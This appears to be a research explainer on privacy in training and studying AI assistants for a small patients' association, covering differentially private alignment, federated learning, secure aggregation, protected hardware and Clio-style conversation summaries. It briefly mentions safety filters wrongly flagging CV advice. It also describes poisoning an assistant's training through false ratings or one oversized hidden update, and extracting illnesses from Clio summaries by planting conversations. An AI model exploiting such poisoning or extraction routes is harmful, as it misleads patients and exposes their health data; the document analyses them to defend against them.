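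Budgets also add up when the office repeats a poll. If it polled members every month for a year, with new coin tosses each time, about nine of a member's twelve answers would match the truth, and anyone with the full list could make a good guess at the member's true answer. The limit on the change in odds would grow from 3 to 3¹², which is more than half a million. Voting on forty rules causes the same problem. To keep the total budget for all forty at ln 3, members would have to answer each question truthfully only 50.7% of the time, and the results would be useless for a group of 300.

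### Noise in the training

Noisy training applies the same principle to a model's weights. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change every weight to fit that example better. The software averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights a small step. To make this private, it first clips each gradient g to a maximum size C:

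clip(g) = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the overall size of the gradient. A gradient twice the permitted size keeps its direction but shrinks by half, so no single example can move the model far. The software then adds random numbers, scaled to C, that hide what remains of any one example's effect:

new weights = old weights − step size × (average of the clipped gradients + noise)

Every step uses some of the budget, and the software tracks the total. Under the simplest rule, two stages of training on the same records, each with ε = 1, add up to a total of 2. If the stages use different people's records, the total stays at 1. More refined accounting gives lower totals for long training runs. Once the training is private, the assistant could answer a million questions without weakening the guarantee.

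*Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first framework of this kind for preference training. It adds noise at all three stages: the initial fine-tuning, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. In the main demonstration, small GPT-2 models were trained to continue film reviews positively, and an existing model scored how positive the results were. The largest model scored close to its non-private result with a privacy budget of 4, but scored lower than the two smaller models when the budget was 1.

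In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) got better results on larger models with an update rule that adapts the step size to each weight. With a privacy budget of 3, Llama-8B matched the score it got without privacy. With a budget of 1 it scored 1.49, worse than the 1.60 reported for a budget of zero, where the model can learn nothing from the data. These budgets are somewhat uncertain because the paper describes two ways of counting them.

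Jiang and colleagues had much less success combining noisy training with direct preference optimisation. Even with a very loose privacy budget of 16, their model favoured the answer people preferred in only 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% without noise, and training took six times as long. They tried several clipping limits, but none clearly improved the results. More tuning might have helped, but a small association is unlikely to have anyone who could do it.

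### Putting the noise somewhere less harmful

A language model has billions of weights, and ordinary noisy training disturbs every weight it trains. Three methods from 2026 add the noise elsewhere.

Cho and Sun (2026) add noise only to the reward model in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*. They also keep that model simple by freezing an existing language model and training one final layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. The main model doesn't change. It writes several answers to each request, and the private reward model picks one.

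This method can only choose among the answers the main model writes. In one example, a user asked for an executive's phone number. The system chose an invented number when it had two or four candidate answers, and a refusal when it had eight or more. The patients would have to pay for several answers to every question, and their assistant's behaviour would depend partly on how many they could afford.

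In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) use private comparisons to produce artificial ones. They group the real comparisons into clusters that seem to reflect similar tastes, and train a small private reward model for each cluster. A language model then writes five answers to each of many public requests. For each request, the software picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and uses that cluster's reward model to find the best and worst answers, which form a new comparison. The office could reuse the resulting data set with any model without further loss of privacy.

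PrivDPO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, randomises only which answer the person chose. Suppose ε is ln 3 again and training has just begun. Ordinary direct preference optimisation would push the model towards a patient's chosen answer with a strength of 0.5. If the software first flipped a quarter of all choices, as in the poll, it would push the right way three times in four and the wrong way once, so the average push would be only 0.25. PrivDPO also pushes the right way three times in four, but with a strength of 1, so the average is 0.5, the same as without noise. As the model learns, the software adjusts the strengths to keep the average correct.

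The scores in the table use different scales and tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Work | What the budget protects | Measure | With privacy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One training example | How positive the reviews are | 0.71 at ε = 1; 3.20 at ε = 4 | 3.32 |
| Chen and colleagues | One training example | Score from an existing reward model | 1.49 at ε = 1; 1.88 at ε = 3 | 1.87 |
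| Cho and Sun | One comparison, including its text | Test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher | 58.9% at ε = 0.5; 59.7% at ε = 2 | — |
| Gao and Yang | One comparison, including its text | Wins against the preferred answers in the test data | 55.1% at ε = 0.5; 56.5% at ε = 2 | 57.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues | One choice, without its text | Test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher | 59.4% at ε = 0.5; 63.6% at ε = 1 | 64.8% |

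Cho and Sun compared their method with two that add noise to the main model, and those scored only 52% to 53%. Their method's result barely improves with a looser privacy budget, which suggests that the simplicity of the reward model limits it more than the noise does.

The artificial comparisons did far better than noisy training on the real ones, which won 37.0% at a budget of 2. But training on the real comparisons without noise won only 38.7%, so much of the gain probably came from the language model that wrote the new answers. Gao and Yang report that their method still led when both approaches used the same requests or the same answer-writing model. With a weaker answer-writing model, however, it lost one test on Llama-3-8B, winning 42.3% against 45.8% for noisy training on the real comparisons.

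Gao and Yang also tried the attack of Feng and colleagues on their models. On Qwen-3-4B, its success rate was 73.5% after ordinary training and 70.2% after noisy training with a budget of 4. This is consistent with the guarantee, because a budget of 4 allows a factor of 55. With the artificial data, the success rate fell to about 51%, even without added noise. Keeping the real text out of the final training was apparently enough to defeat this attack, but without noise there is no guarantee that a better attack would fail.

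### One rating or everything a person wrote

PrivDPO can stay close to ordinary training partly because it protects less than the other methods in the table. Jiang and colleagues assume that the requests and answers are already public and that only the choice between answers is secret. This assumption fits the channel in which patients judge sample answers to invented requests. A member could prefer the frank answer about doses without the finished model revealing that preference.

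It doesn't fit ratings of real conversations, where the request is usually the most sensitive part. Cho and Sun give the example of a message from a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who has had early-onset Parkinson's for two years and is considering switching drugs. The message contains no name, but a colleague might recognise the writer. Their method therefore protects the request, both answers and the choice between them.

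Even this covers only one comparison at a time. If a patient contributed ten, the ε for all of them together is ten times as large. With an ε of 1 per comparison, the model can change the odds by a factor of at most 2.7 for someone who contributed one comparison, but by up to about 22,000 for someone who contributed ten. The members who use the assistant most would therefore get the least protection, and they are probably the sickest or most anxious, with the most to hide.

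A better method would protect everything a member contributed. The office could combine all her gradients into one, clip the result, and add enough noise to hide it. She would then have the same guarantee whether she had rated two answers or two hundred, although her two-hundredth rating would add little to her influence. Gao and Yang mention an existing method, AUP-RLHF, that protects people's choices in this way but not the text.

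To combine a member's ratings, the software has to know which ones are hers, and the unlinkable codes from the sealed envelopes would prevent that. The codes do limit each member to sixty ratings a year, so the office could set the budget for each rating at one sixtieth of what it wants for a person. That would work in principle, but it would add far more noise than most members need, because it would protect everyone as if they had used all sixty codes.

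Wu and colleagues assumed that each person contributes to only one of their three training stages. To meet that condition, an association of 300 members would probably have to give up two thirds of its data at every stage. If the same members contribute to all three stages, their privacy losses add up.

### A limit on manipulation

The same inequality limits how much anyone can change the model on purpose. If δ is zero, one person's data, whether true or false, can make no outcome more than e^ε times as likely. For k people acting together, the limit is then e^(kε), because replacing each person's record multiplies it by e^ε.

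Suppose that if the member whose brother owns a pharmacy submits no ratings, training has a 1% chance of producing an assistant that recommends it. If each person has a budget of 1, her ratings could raise that chance to at most 2.7%. If four people help her, the five of them could multiply the chance by up to 148, which puts the limit above 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. With a budget of 0.1 per person, the five of them could raise the chance to at most about 1.6%.

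This protection depends on the budget applying to each person. If it applies to each rating instead, someone who submits a hundred ratings counts as a hundred people. In the MIT feedback-poisoning experiments, about a hundred tainted ratings had a measurable effect. Clipping and noise might still weaken such an attack, but a budget of 1 per rating wouldn't guarantee it. The same problem arises when one person has several accounts.

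Private training limits the influence of a saboteur and of someone who has noticed a real danger equally. If one patient reports that the assistant recommended a combination of drugs that put her in hospital, training must produce almost the same model as it would have without her report. She needs another way to report the danger, such as telling a pharmacist, who could write a rule about the two drugs without mentioning her.

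### What small groups and rare needs lose

Thirty of the 300 members take a second drug. If the office used the coin-toss poll to find out how many do, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 1 to 59. In a group of 30,000 with the same proportion, the estimate would be 3,000, give or take about 300. Collecting the true answers and adding noise to the total would solve the problem for this one question, but training a model means estimating many things at once.

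Cho and Sun show how the cost depends on the size of the group. For a reward model with d adjustable numbers and n comparisons, the loss in quality is at most on the order of

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

where the formula omits constants and slowly growing factors. The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the additional cost of privacy. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the first term shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by 10,000. Large companies can therefore get privacy almost free in this model, while a small association may find that it uses up most of the benefit of training.

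It could even make the assistant worse. In Cho and Sun's simulations with 1,000 comparisons and a budget of 1, under a setting that strongly discouraged change, noisy direct preference optimisation produced a model almost five times as far from the best possible one as the starting model was. Their own method closed a little over half of the starting model's distance. Under a looser setting, the two methods performed about equally well. At 150 ratings a month, the patients would need about seven months to collect 1,000 comparisons, and the experiments on real language models used tens of thousands.

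Rare needs have another disadvantage that better engineering can't fully remove. Cho and Sun prove a lower limit on the loss for any private method by constructing two imaginary populations whose preferences differ only on one rare kind of request. To tell them apart, a training method would have to react strongly to the few relevant comparisons. Differential privacy forbids this, because a strong reaction would reveal that those comparisons were in the data. This is a worst case, but it resembles that of the patients on the second drug, whose warning matters a great deal to them and to nobody else.

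Clipping probably adds to the problem. Gradients can be especially large when the model assigns an answer a very low probability, and unusual requests are more likely to lead to such answers. Clipping would then shrink the contributions the model could learn the most from.

Gao and Yang's clusters could help some minorities. A cluster that contains a tenth of the comparisons determines about a tenth of the artificial ones, so its preferences aren't lost in an average. But the method discards clusters with too few comparisons, because the size of the smallest cluster determines the privacy loss. Five clusters are reasonable for 14,000 comparisons, but with a few hundred, the thirty patients might well be in a cluster that the method discards.

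Several patients' associations could pool their data to reach 30,000 members. About 3,000 people would then support the warning about the second drug, and it could remain detectable despite the noise. But each association would have less control over its own assistant, because the preferences of the other associations' members would also count.

A group of 300 that wants to stay independent would do better to save its privacy budget for a few important questions. It could hold one private poll about costs, publish the total with a little noise added, and let members write a rule in response. For most other matters it could use invented requests, which contain far less private information. The group would need noise most when training on real conversations, but that is also where noise would harm the results most.

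Such training also would not stop the two people in the office from reading the conversations, because with every method in the table the operator collects the original data before adding noise.

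## Keeping conversations on personal devices or in protected hardware

Members' phones could keep conversations private from the office by doing the training themselves or by sending encrypted conversations to a computer whose operator can't read them. The association could also leave the main model in the cloud and keep only each member's personal details on her phone.

### Training on members' phones

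In federated learning, the model travels and the conversations stay where they are. A server sends the current model to some of the phones. Each phone trains it for a few steps on its owner's data and returns the changed weights, which the server averages:

new weights = Σ (share of phone i) × (weights from phone i)

When the server combines the phones' updates, it usually gives more weight to phones with more data. It then sends out the new model for another round. Google has trained next-word prediction for its Android keyboard this way, and Apple has trained speech recognition for Siri, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

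Keyboard models are far smaller than chatbot models. *Vision Paper* (2026) calculates that a model with 70 billion weights would require each phone to send about 280 gigabytes per round. The usual solution is to freeze the model and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, this cuts the traffic from about 28 gigabytes to 14 megabytes, but the phone still has to run the whole model while it trains.

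*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes FedBis, a system in which phones train a selector, a model that only chooses between two answers, instead of the chatbot. A small model on the phone gives two answers to each of the owner's questions, the owner picks the better one, and the phone trains the selector on these choices. The server averages everyone's selectors and uses the result to choose between pairs of answers that the chatbot has written to other requests. It then trains the chatbot on these artificial choices with direct preference optimisation, so the chatbot never trains on a member's own words.

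The researchers tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, treating 53 human raters as 53 devices. An automatic judge preferred summaries by Gemma-2B, a small model, to human-written ones 67% of the time before training and 87% after training with the best selector. Training the same model directly on the raters' comparisons, also in federated form, lowered that rate to 49%, perhaps because the comparisons contained text unlike the model's own. On open questions, Gemma-2B's win rate against GPT-4 rose only from 2.4% to 4.6% at best.

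### When the phones disagree

Training can be just as accurate when the data is kept apart. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trained a model to predict how different countries answer opinion polls. The federated version scored about 4% higher than the central one on countries outside the training data, and converged in 634 rounds instead of 1,180. These round counts overstate the difference in speed, because each federated round included six passes through the local data, compared with one pass in each central round. Each "device" held a whole country's answers, so the equivalent for the patients would be several associations training together, with each office still holding its own members' data.

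Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, studied people with opposing preferences. They simulated 40 people, some preferring elementary explanations and others PhD-level ones, with a similar split over humour. They also used choices that 34 real people had made when judging summaries. The table shows how often a reward model predicted a person's choice before and after a little further training on that person's data.

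| Training method | Four equal groups | Groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 | Real raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 51.8% → 53.7% | 56.0% → 56.9% | 58.1% → 61.0% |
| Federated | 50.4% → 92.5% | 55.6% → 90.6% | 60.8% → 63.0% |
| Federated, with groups balanced | 49.2% → 94.6% | 55.0% → 92.4% | 60.6% → 64.4% |

With equal groups, the shared federated model performed no better than chance because the groups' opposite preferences cancelled out. It had still learned to recognise humour and difficulty, so each phone could quickly adapt the model to its owner's preferences. The differences among real raters are small and come from a single run.

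The impressive figures, though, come from 40 separate reward models. An association that wants one default has to use the shared model, which predicts choices about as well as a coin toss. If the groups are unequal in size, the shared model can favor the larger ones. In a shorter run with the 15, 15, 5 and 5 split, it predicted the choices of one large group 98% of the time and those of one small group only about 10% of the time. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) gives each person a private adapter that never leaves the device, on the grounds that an intensive care doctor's preferences should not be averaged with those of someone choosing a restaurant. That is sensible for those two people, but it does not give the patients a common rule about doses.

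Somebody must decide how the server combines conflicting signals into a common rule. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki had each country's local model score the chatbot's answers and compared ways of merging the scores. One method gave more weight to countries that the chatbot had served badly so far. In one ranking test, it raised the average score to 0.61, from 0.58 under plain averaging, but lowered the worst-served country's score to 0.45, from 0.47. The patients could vote on the merging rule without revealing anything about themselves.

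Protecting small groups can itself reveal private information. To balance the groups, the server in Kim and colleagues' method has to identify which phones belong together. It does this by training several models and finding which one best fits each phone's data. If one group turned out to be the thirty patients on the second drug, the server would have a list of their phones without reading any of their conversations.

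### Random masks that cancel

An attacker can also reconstruct private data from the weights that a phone sends back (So et al., 2021, *LightSecAgg*). Secure aggregation hides each phone's weights from the server by masking them with random numbers that disappear when the weights are summed.

Suppose phones A, B and C have to report changes of 4, 7 and 1 to a single weight. All numbers run from 0 to 99 and then wrap around, like hours on a clock. Each pair shares a secret random number: 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 31 for B and C. One phone in each pair adds the number to its change, and the other subtracts it.

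| Phone | True change | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 50 + 20 | 74 |
| B | 7 | − 50 + 31 | 88 |
| C | 1 | − 20 − 31 | 50 |

The server adds 74, 88 and 50 to get 212, which wraps around to 12, the sum of 4, 7 and 1. Because the masks are random, phone A's 74 could just as well hide any other number.

If phone A loses its connection before it reports, the server gets 38 instead of 8, because the masks that B and C share with A no longer cancel. Beforehand, the phones split the keys behind their masks into pieces and give the pieces to one another, so any two phones can help the server rebuild A's masks and correct the total. But if A's 74 then arrived late, the server could subtract the rebuilt masks and read the 4. Each phone therefore adds another mask of its own, which the table leaves out. The other phones help the server remove either this extra mask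 or the shared ones, but never both for the same phone.

Three phones are too few, because B and C could subtract their own numbers from the total and find A's. Larger groups hide each member better, but more phones drop out of them, and rebuilding masks is slow. A method by So and colleagues rebuilds one combined mask however many phones drop out. In tests with up to 200 users, it ran 8.5 to 12.7 times faster than the original protocol.

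Secure aggregation is also hard to combine well with differential privacy. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) notes that the privacy guarantees for models trained this way still fall substantially short of what a trusted party could offer by collecting the data and adding the noise itself. Protected hardware is meant to serve as that trusted party.

### Checking the code before sending anything

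A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer that keeps its contents secret even from the people who run the machine. The chip can also produce an attestation, which is a signed statement of exactly which software is running inside.

Daly and colleagues describe how Google now uses such hardware for its keyboard. Before a phone uploads anything, it fetches an encryption key from a key manager that itself runs in sealed hardware. The phone checks that a public log lists both the key manager's software and an access policy containing the full training program and fingerprints of the software that will run it. The phone encrypts its data only if both are listed, and it ties the encrypted data to that policy. The key manager later releases the decryption key only to machines whose attestation matches the policy. If Google altered the training program after the upload, the altered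 version could not decrypt the data.

The check establishes only that the program is public. Somebody still has to read the program to judge whether it is harmless, which includes confirming that it adds enough noise before it releases a result.

The new system also trains models better than the old one, which computed updates on phones. For a Japanese keyboard model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. The new system is faster because a phone can encrypt data in far less time than it takes to train on it. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast with the new English model as with the existing one, though the new model had used only a third of the privacy budget.

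So far, Google has trained models of up to 10 million weights this way, about 700 times smaller than a 7-billion-weight chatbot. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) predicts that the approach will extend to large language models. Running a finished chatbot in protected hardware is further along. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing do this for tasks such as summarising text, though their guarantees and openness to outside inspection differ. The patients could use such a service to keep their questions from the hosting company, but their questions would then not improve the assistant for anyone else.

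An access policy could also give members control over training. They could vote on the training program, and their phones would send data only to the program they chose. The weak point is the app that enforces this restriction, since whoever updates the app could remove the check.

Members would also have to trust the chip. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) described hardware that reliably resists attack as an open challenge, and Daly and colleagues still acknowledge limitations in current hardware.

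### Answering from pooled records

A group can also use protected hardware to share experiences without training a model. *Secure Community Transformers*, a 2023 paper by South, Zyskind and colleagues at MIT, proposes this for groups such as people with the same rare disease. Members encrypt their records so that only the protected hardware can decrypt them. A language model running there rewrites each sensitive record without identifying details, and the member who wrote the record can check the new version and delete it if it reveals too much. When another member asks for, say, a good local specialist, the system searches the rewritten records, adds the relevant ones before the question, and sends both to a language model.

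The proposal gives more weight to governance than most technical work on privacy does. The community can dissolve the system and delete everything at any time. Extracting raw data requires approval from a majority of an elected or appointed board, with each member using their own cryptographic key, so the two people in the patients' office couldn't do it alone.

South and colleagues present a design but do not measure how well it protects anyone. In their demonstration, GPT-4 removed names from a text, including the name of the clinic, which another patient might have needed. They concede that someone who knows the community could still recognise the text's author. The strongest models at the time were available only from outside companies, so getting a good answer would have meant sending the retrieved records outside the sealed hardware. The systems from Apple, Google and Meta show that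 companies can now run the language model inside protected hardware too.

### A small model that knows the patient

In the last design, the large model runs on someone else's computer but doesn't receive the user's background information. *CoSteer* (Lv, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model on the user's device to adjust the large model's answer one word at a time.

Suppose a patient asks what happens if she misses a dose, and her phone holds a note that she likes direct answers. The large model sees only the question. It gives "Please" a 60% chance of being the first word, as in "Please contact your clinic", and "Missing" a 40% chance, as in "Missing one dose usually…". It sends these probabilities to the phone. There the small model makes two predictions, one without the note and one with it. Without the note it rates the words equally, and with it "Missing" rises to 80% and "Please"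 falls to 20%. The phone applies the difference to the large model's probabilities:

new score = p(large) × [p(small, with note) / p(small, without note)]^β

With β, the strength of the adjustment, set to 1, "Please" scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and "Missing" scores 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. When the scores are rescaled to add up to 100%, "Missing" has a 73% chance of being picked. The phone picks a word and sends it back to the large model, which predicts the next one.

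This simplified version is called LightCoSteer. The full method refines the probabilities 20 times for each word and penalises straying too far from the large model's original prediction. Lv and colleagues tested it on personalised writing, among other tasks, and used GPT-4o to score how well the text fitted the user.

| Large and small model | Small, with profile | Large, without profile | CoSteer | Large, with profile |
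|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 1.5B | 7.63 | 7.63 | 8.50 | 8.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B and 7B | 8.60 | 7.87 | 8.64 | 8.76 |
| Llama, 8B and 1B | 7.52 | 7.13 | 7.73 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3, 32B and 0.6B | 7.79 | 8.22 | 8.56 | 9.03 |

CoSteer recovers much of the quality that the large model loses without the profile. In the second row, however, the small model does almost as well alone, so someone whose device can run a 7-billion-weight model may not need the cloud for this task. With the Llama pair, CoSteer's overall quality was 7.29, lower than the large model's 7.69 without any profile. CoSteer is also slower, producing about 9 words or word fragments a second, compared with 24 for the large model alone. A variant that stops adjusting once the large model is confident produces 21 a second, with somewhat lower quality on most measures.

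The cloud still receives the question and every word of the answer, because it needs each word to predict the next. The profile itself stays on the device, but an answer can reveal what it contains, so Lv and colleagues' description of the private data as never leaving the device is only partly true. If the reply begins "Since you also take…", the operator can read the name of the second drug. This is weak protection for the patients, whose questions are often the most sensitive part.

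It also moves control away from the group. CoSteer sends nothing back that could improve the shared default, and a strong enough adjustment could make an answer break a rule the members voted for.

### What the operator can no longer see

Hiding the conversations does not stop the finished model from repeating them, so the association would still need to add noise. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* recommends combining differential privacy, which limits what the result reveals, with techniques that protect data during the computation, such as secure aggregation and sealed hardware.

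Secrecy also protects people who abuse the system. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that when secure aggregation hides individual updates, an attacker can submit any erroneous weights undetected. The member whose brother owns a pharmacy would no longer need hundreds of ratings, since one phone with altered software could send a single enormous update. Sealed hardware can limit this attack because the program inside can read each contribution and shrink oversized ones before combining them. But the program can catch only the kinds of abuse its programmers anticipated, and nobody in the office could check the ratings afterwards to learn why the assistant had begun recommending one pharmacy.

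The office would also be unable to see what honest members ask about. Training on hidden conversations might improve the assistant's answers about making a prescription last longer, but the office wouldn't learn that forty people had asked, so it would have no reason to negotiate a lower price for the drug.

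## Learning from summaries of many private conversations

The office can learn what members ask about without reading their messages. Software reads the conversations and shows the office only the patterns that many conversations share. The office might learn, for example, that forty members ask how to make a prescription last longer, without learning who they are.

The operator still holds every conversation in full, so members depend on the people in the office looking only at the summaries.

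### From conversations to clusters

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026). Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Clio*.

First, a language model reads each conversation and answers a preset question about it, such as what the user wanted the assistant to do. The model is told to leave out private details. A patient's long account of her finances and medication might become "the user asks whether a lower dose would make a prescription last longer".

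Software then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups answers with similar embeddings into clusters. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a stronger model reads a sample of the answers, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and short description. Finally, a model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the software removes those with low grades.

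At 2024 prices, this cost about $49 for 100,000 conversations. The patients' 15,000 answers a month would have cost less than $8 to process, even if each came from a separate conversation.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. It sorted them into 20 broad topics with 94% accuracy, and sorted a similar set about harmful subjects with 84% accuracy. The researchers also ran an automated privacy check on 5,000 real conversations. The check found private information in about 10% of the conversations, about 1.5% of the individual summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. Anthropic has since replaced the models behind these results.

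Clio's privacy scale doesn't suit small groups. It allows a description that narrows its subject down to a few thousand people, but not one that points to a particular small organisation. Anyone who reads the association's summaries already knows that they describe some of its 300 members, so every summary would fail this standard if the grader were told where it came from.

### Good practice without proof

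Tamkin and colleagues say that differential privacy is difficult to apply to such rich descriptions, so Clio applies several imperfect safeguards in sequence. All but the minimum cluster size depend on a language model following its instructions, so a weakness in the models could make several fail at once.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) shows that summaries can leak private details when they quote conversations. Mehta planted invented contact details and other unique strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. Summaries that quoted example conversations revealed a planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and deleted anything that looked like an identifier. These changes stopped every leak but also removed 22 of the 54 clusters. They worked partly because the filter looked for strings like the ones he had planted. It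 would not have caught an identifying description such as "the woman who fainted at last year's conference".

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio's design against an attacker. They ran their own copy of Clio on real public chats and added invented medical conversations. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the person's illness. The attacker could add conversations to the collection but see only the finished summaries.

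With Claude models running the system, the attacker named the right illness for up to 39% of targets, compared with 22% for a language model that guessed from age, gender and symptom alone. The attacker could also tell which answers to trust. When the attacker answered only if a summary seemed to reveal the illness, it gave answers for 17% of targets with Claude and 65% with the most vulnerable family of models, and nearly all of those answers were correct.

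Each safeguard failed in its own way:

- **Removing private details:** the Claude model that wrote the individual summaries left the illness in 49% of them. Its instructions mentioned names and addresses but not illnesses.
- **Minimum cluster size:** this counted the attacker's conversations along with the genuine ones.
- **The final privacy check:** this passed all 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted an illness, and gave more than half of them the top grade. A stronger model did no better.

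Larger collections were safer. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the summaries revealed the illness of 26% of targets in a collection of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from summaries the company was about to publish, and identified nobody. Anthropic considers an attack with planted conversations possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because the attacker wouldn't know a study's dates or questions in advance and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic.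 Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a service of its size, but it gives the patients little reassurance. Their office would probably summarise every conversation on a predictable schedule, and the collection would be small enough for the attack to work fairly often. Members also know a good deal about each other's symptoms.

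### Adding noise to the clusters and keywords

Urania, a system from Google, adds differential privacy, the mathematical limit on how much one record can change a result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, begin as Clio does, by turning a short summary of each conversation into an embedding. The next steps differ:

1. The software adds noise when it chooses the centres of the clusters, then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
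2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
3. A language model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200.
4. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
5. Another model writes the description from those keywords alone.

The last model never receives a conversation, so an instruction hidden in one conversation can't make it reveal another person's illness. The privacy guarantee holds even if the models don't follow their instructions.

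The total privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for cluster centres, cluster sizes and keyword counts, plus 1 for the keyword list if it comes from the same conversations. The researchers ran Urania on a public collection of chats and checked how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio it still covered.

| Total budget (ε) | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
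| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest of these privacy budgets, an ε of 5, is loose because it allows one conversation to make an outcome up to about 148 times as likely. Yet that budget left only about 300 clusters, compared with 3,700 at the loosest setting.

A language model that compared summaries from Urania and a simplified version of Clio chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But when it scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Urania's summaries were often too broad to be useful. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

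Liu and colleagues also tested for leaks by trying to tell from the summaries whether a collection of 100 conversations included a particular one about health. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, they scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. This test was too weak to show much, because even the unprotected system hardly leaked. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues is more informative. When the attacker was confident enough to name an illness, it was always right against Clio's design, but right only 15% to 51% of the time against Urania at a budget of 25. At a budget of 50, the attacker was again always right with one family of models.

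Urania limits the effect of a single conversation, so someone who has fifty gets a much weaker guarantee. With enough data, though, the privacy budget can be so small that this hardly matters. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Google's Gemini to create or edit images. Their total budget was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the odds of any given result by at most about 4%. For someone with fifty conversations, the budget would add up to at most 2.

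After dropping clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, the researchers still had about 800. Many were quite specific, such as "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing" and "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". However, the noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded different kinds of request. An association of 300 could not expect to learn anything with a privacy budget this small.

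### Finding needs nobody raises in a meeting

In CIP's Community Models, people tended to name abstract values before concrete needs. Summaries of conversations start from the needs, and Clio can find needs that staff haven't thought of.

The forty patients who stretch their prescriptions would meet a minimum cluster size of 25 people, but only if the software grouped them together. Anthropic warns that small differences in wording can split a topic. If 22 of the patients end up in a cluster about money and 18 in one about doses, and nobody else joins them, both clusters are dropped. With a minimum of 50, even a cluster of all forty would be dropped. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. That would make little difference to the company, but a small group that did the same would lose most of what it could learn.

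Another approach is to decide in advance what to count. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) presents a system that starts from a fixed list of subjects. For the association, a pharmacist might list missed doses, side effects, pregnancy and cost. The software divides each member's contribution among the subjects she asked about, caps her total, and adds noise to the sum for each subject. A language model writes a report from the noisy sums, and another program rejects any claim the sums don't support.

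The cap covers everything a member writes, however often she uses the assistant. If the cap is 1, ε is 1, and each of the forty members devotes a quarter of her conversations to cost, the true total for cost is 10. Laplace noise would change that total by at most 3 in 95% of cases, so the office would see that cost matters. Because the list stays the same, the office could check again in six months, though this would use more of the privacy budget.

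But if the pharmacist didn't think to list cost as a subject, the report couldn't include it. The office could look for missing subjects in public conversations or another association's published findings, since the guarantee only requires that the list not come from the conversations the office is about to count.

### Writing test cases and looking for failures

Summaries can also make invented requests more realistic. If a summary shows that members ask about taking smaller doses to save money, the office can invent a patient who does this and have members compare sample answers. According to *Clio*, a reference page on Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, clusters of real use informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in one test of that model. Summaries omit the original wording, so the office would still have to imagine how a frightened or ashamed person writes.

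Finding the assistant's mistakes this way is harder. Clio did help Anthropic discover that its safety filters wrongly flagged people who wanted advice on their CVs. But when Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something to criticise every time, even when it behaved well. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions tend to be uncharitable, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice".

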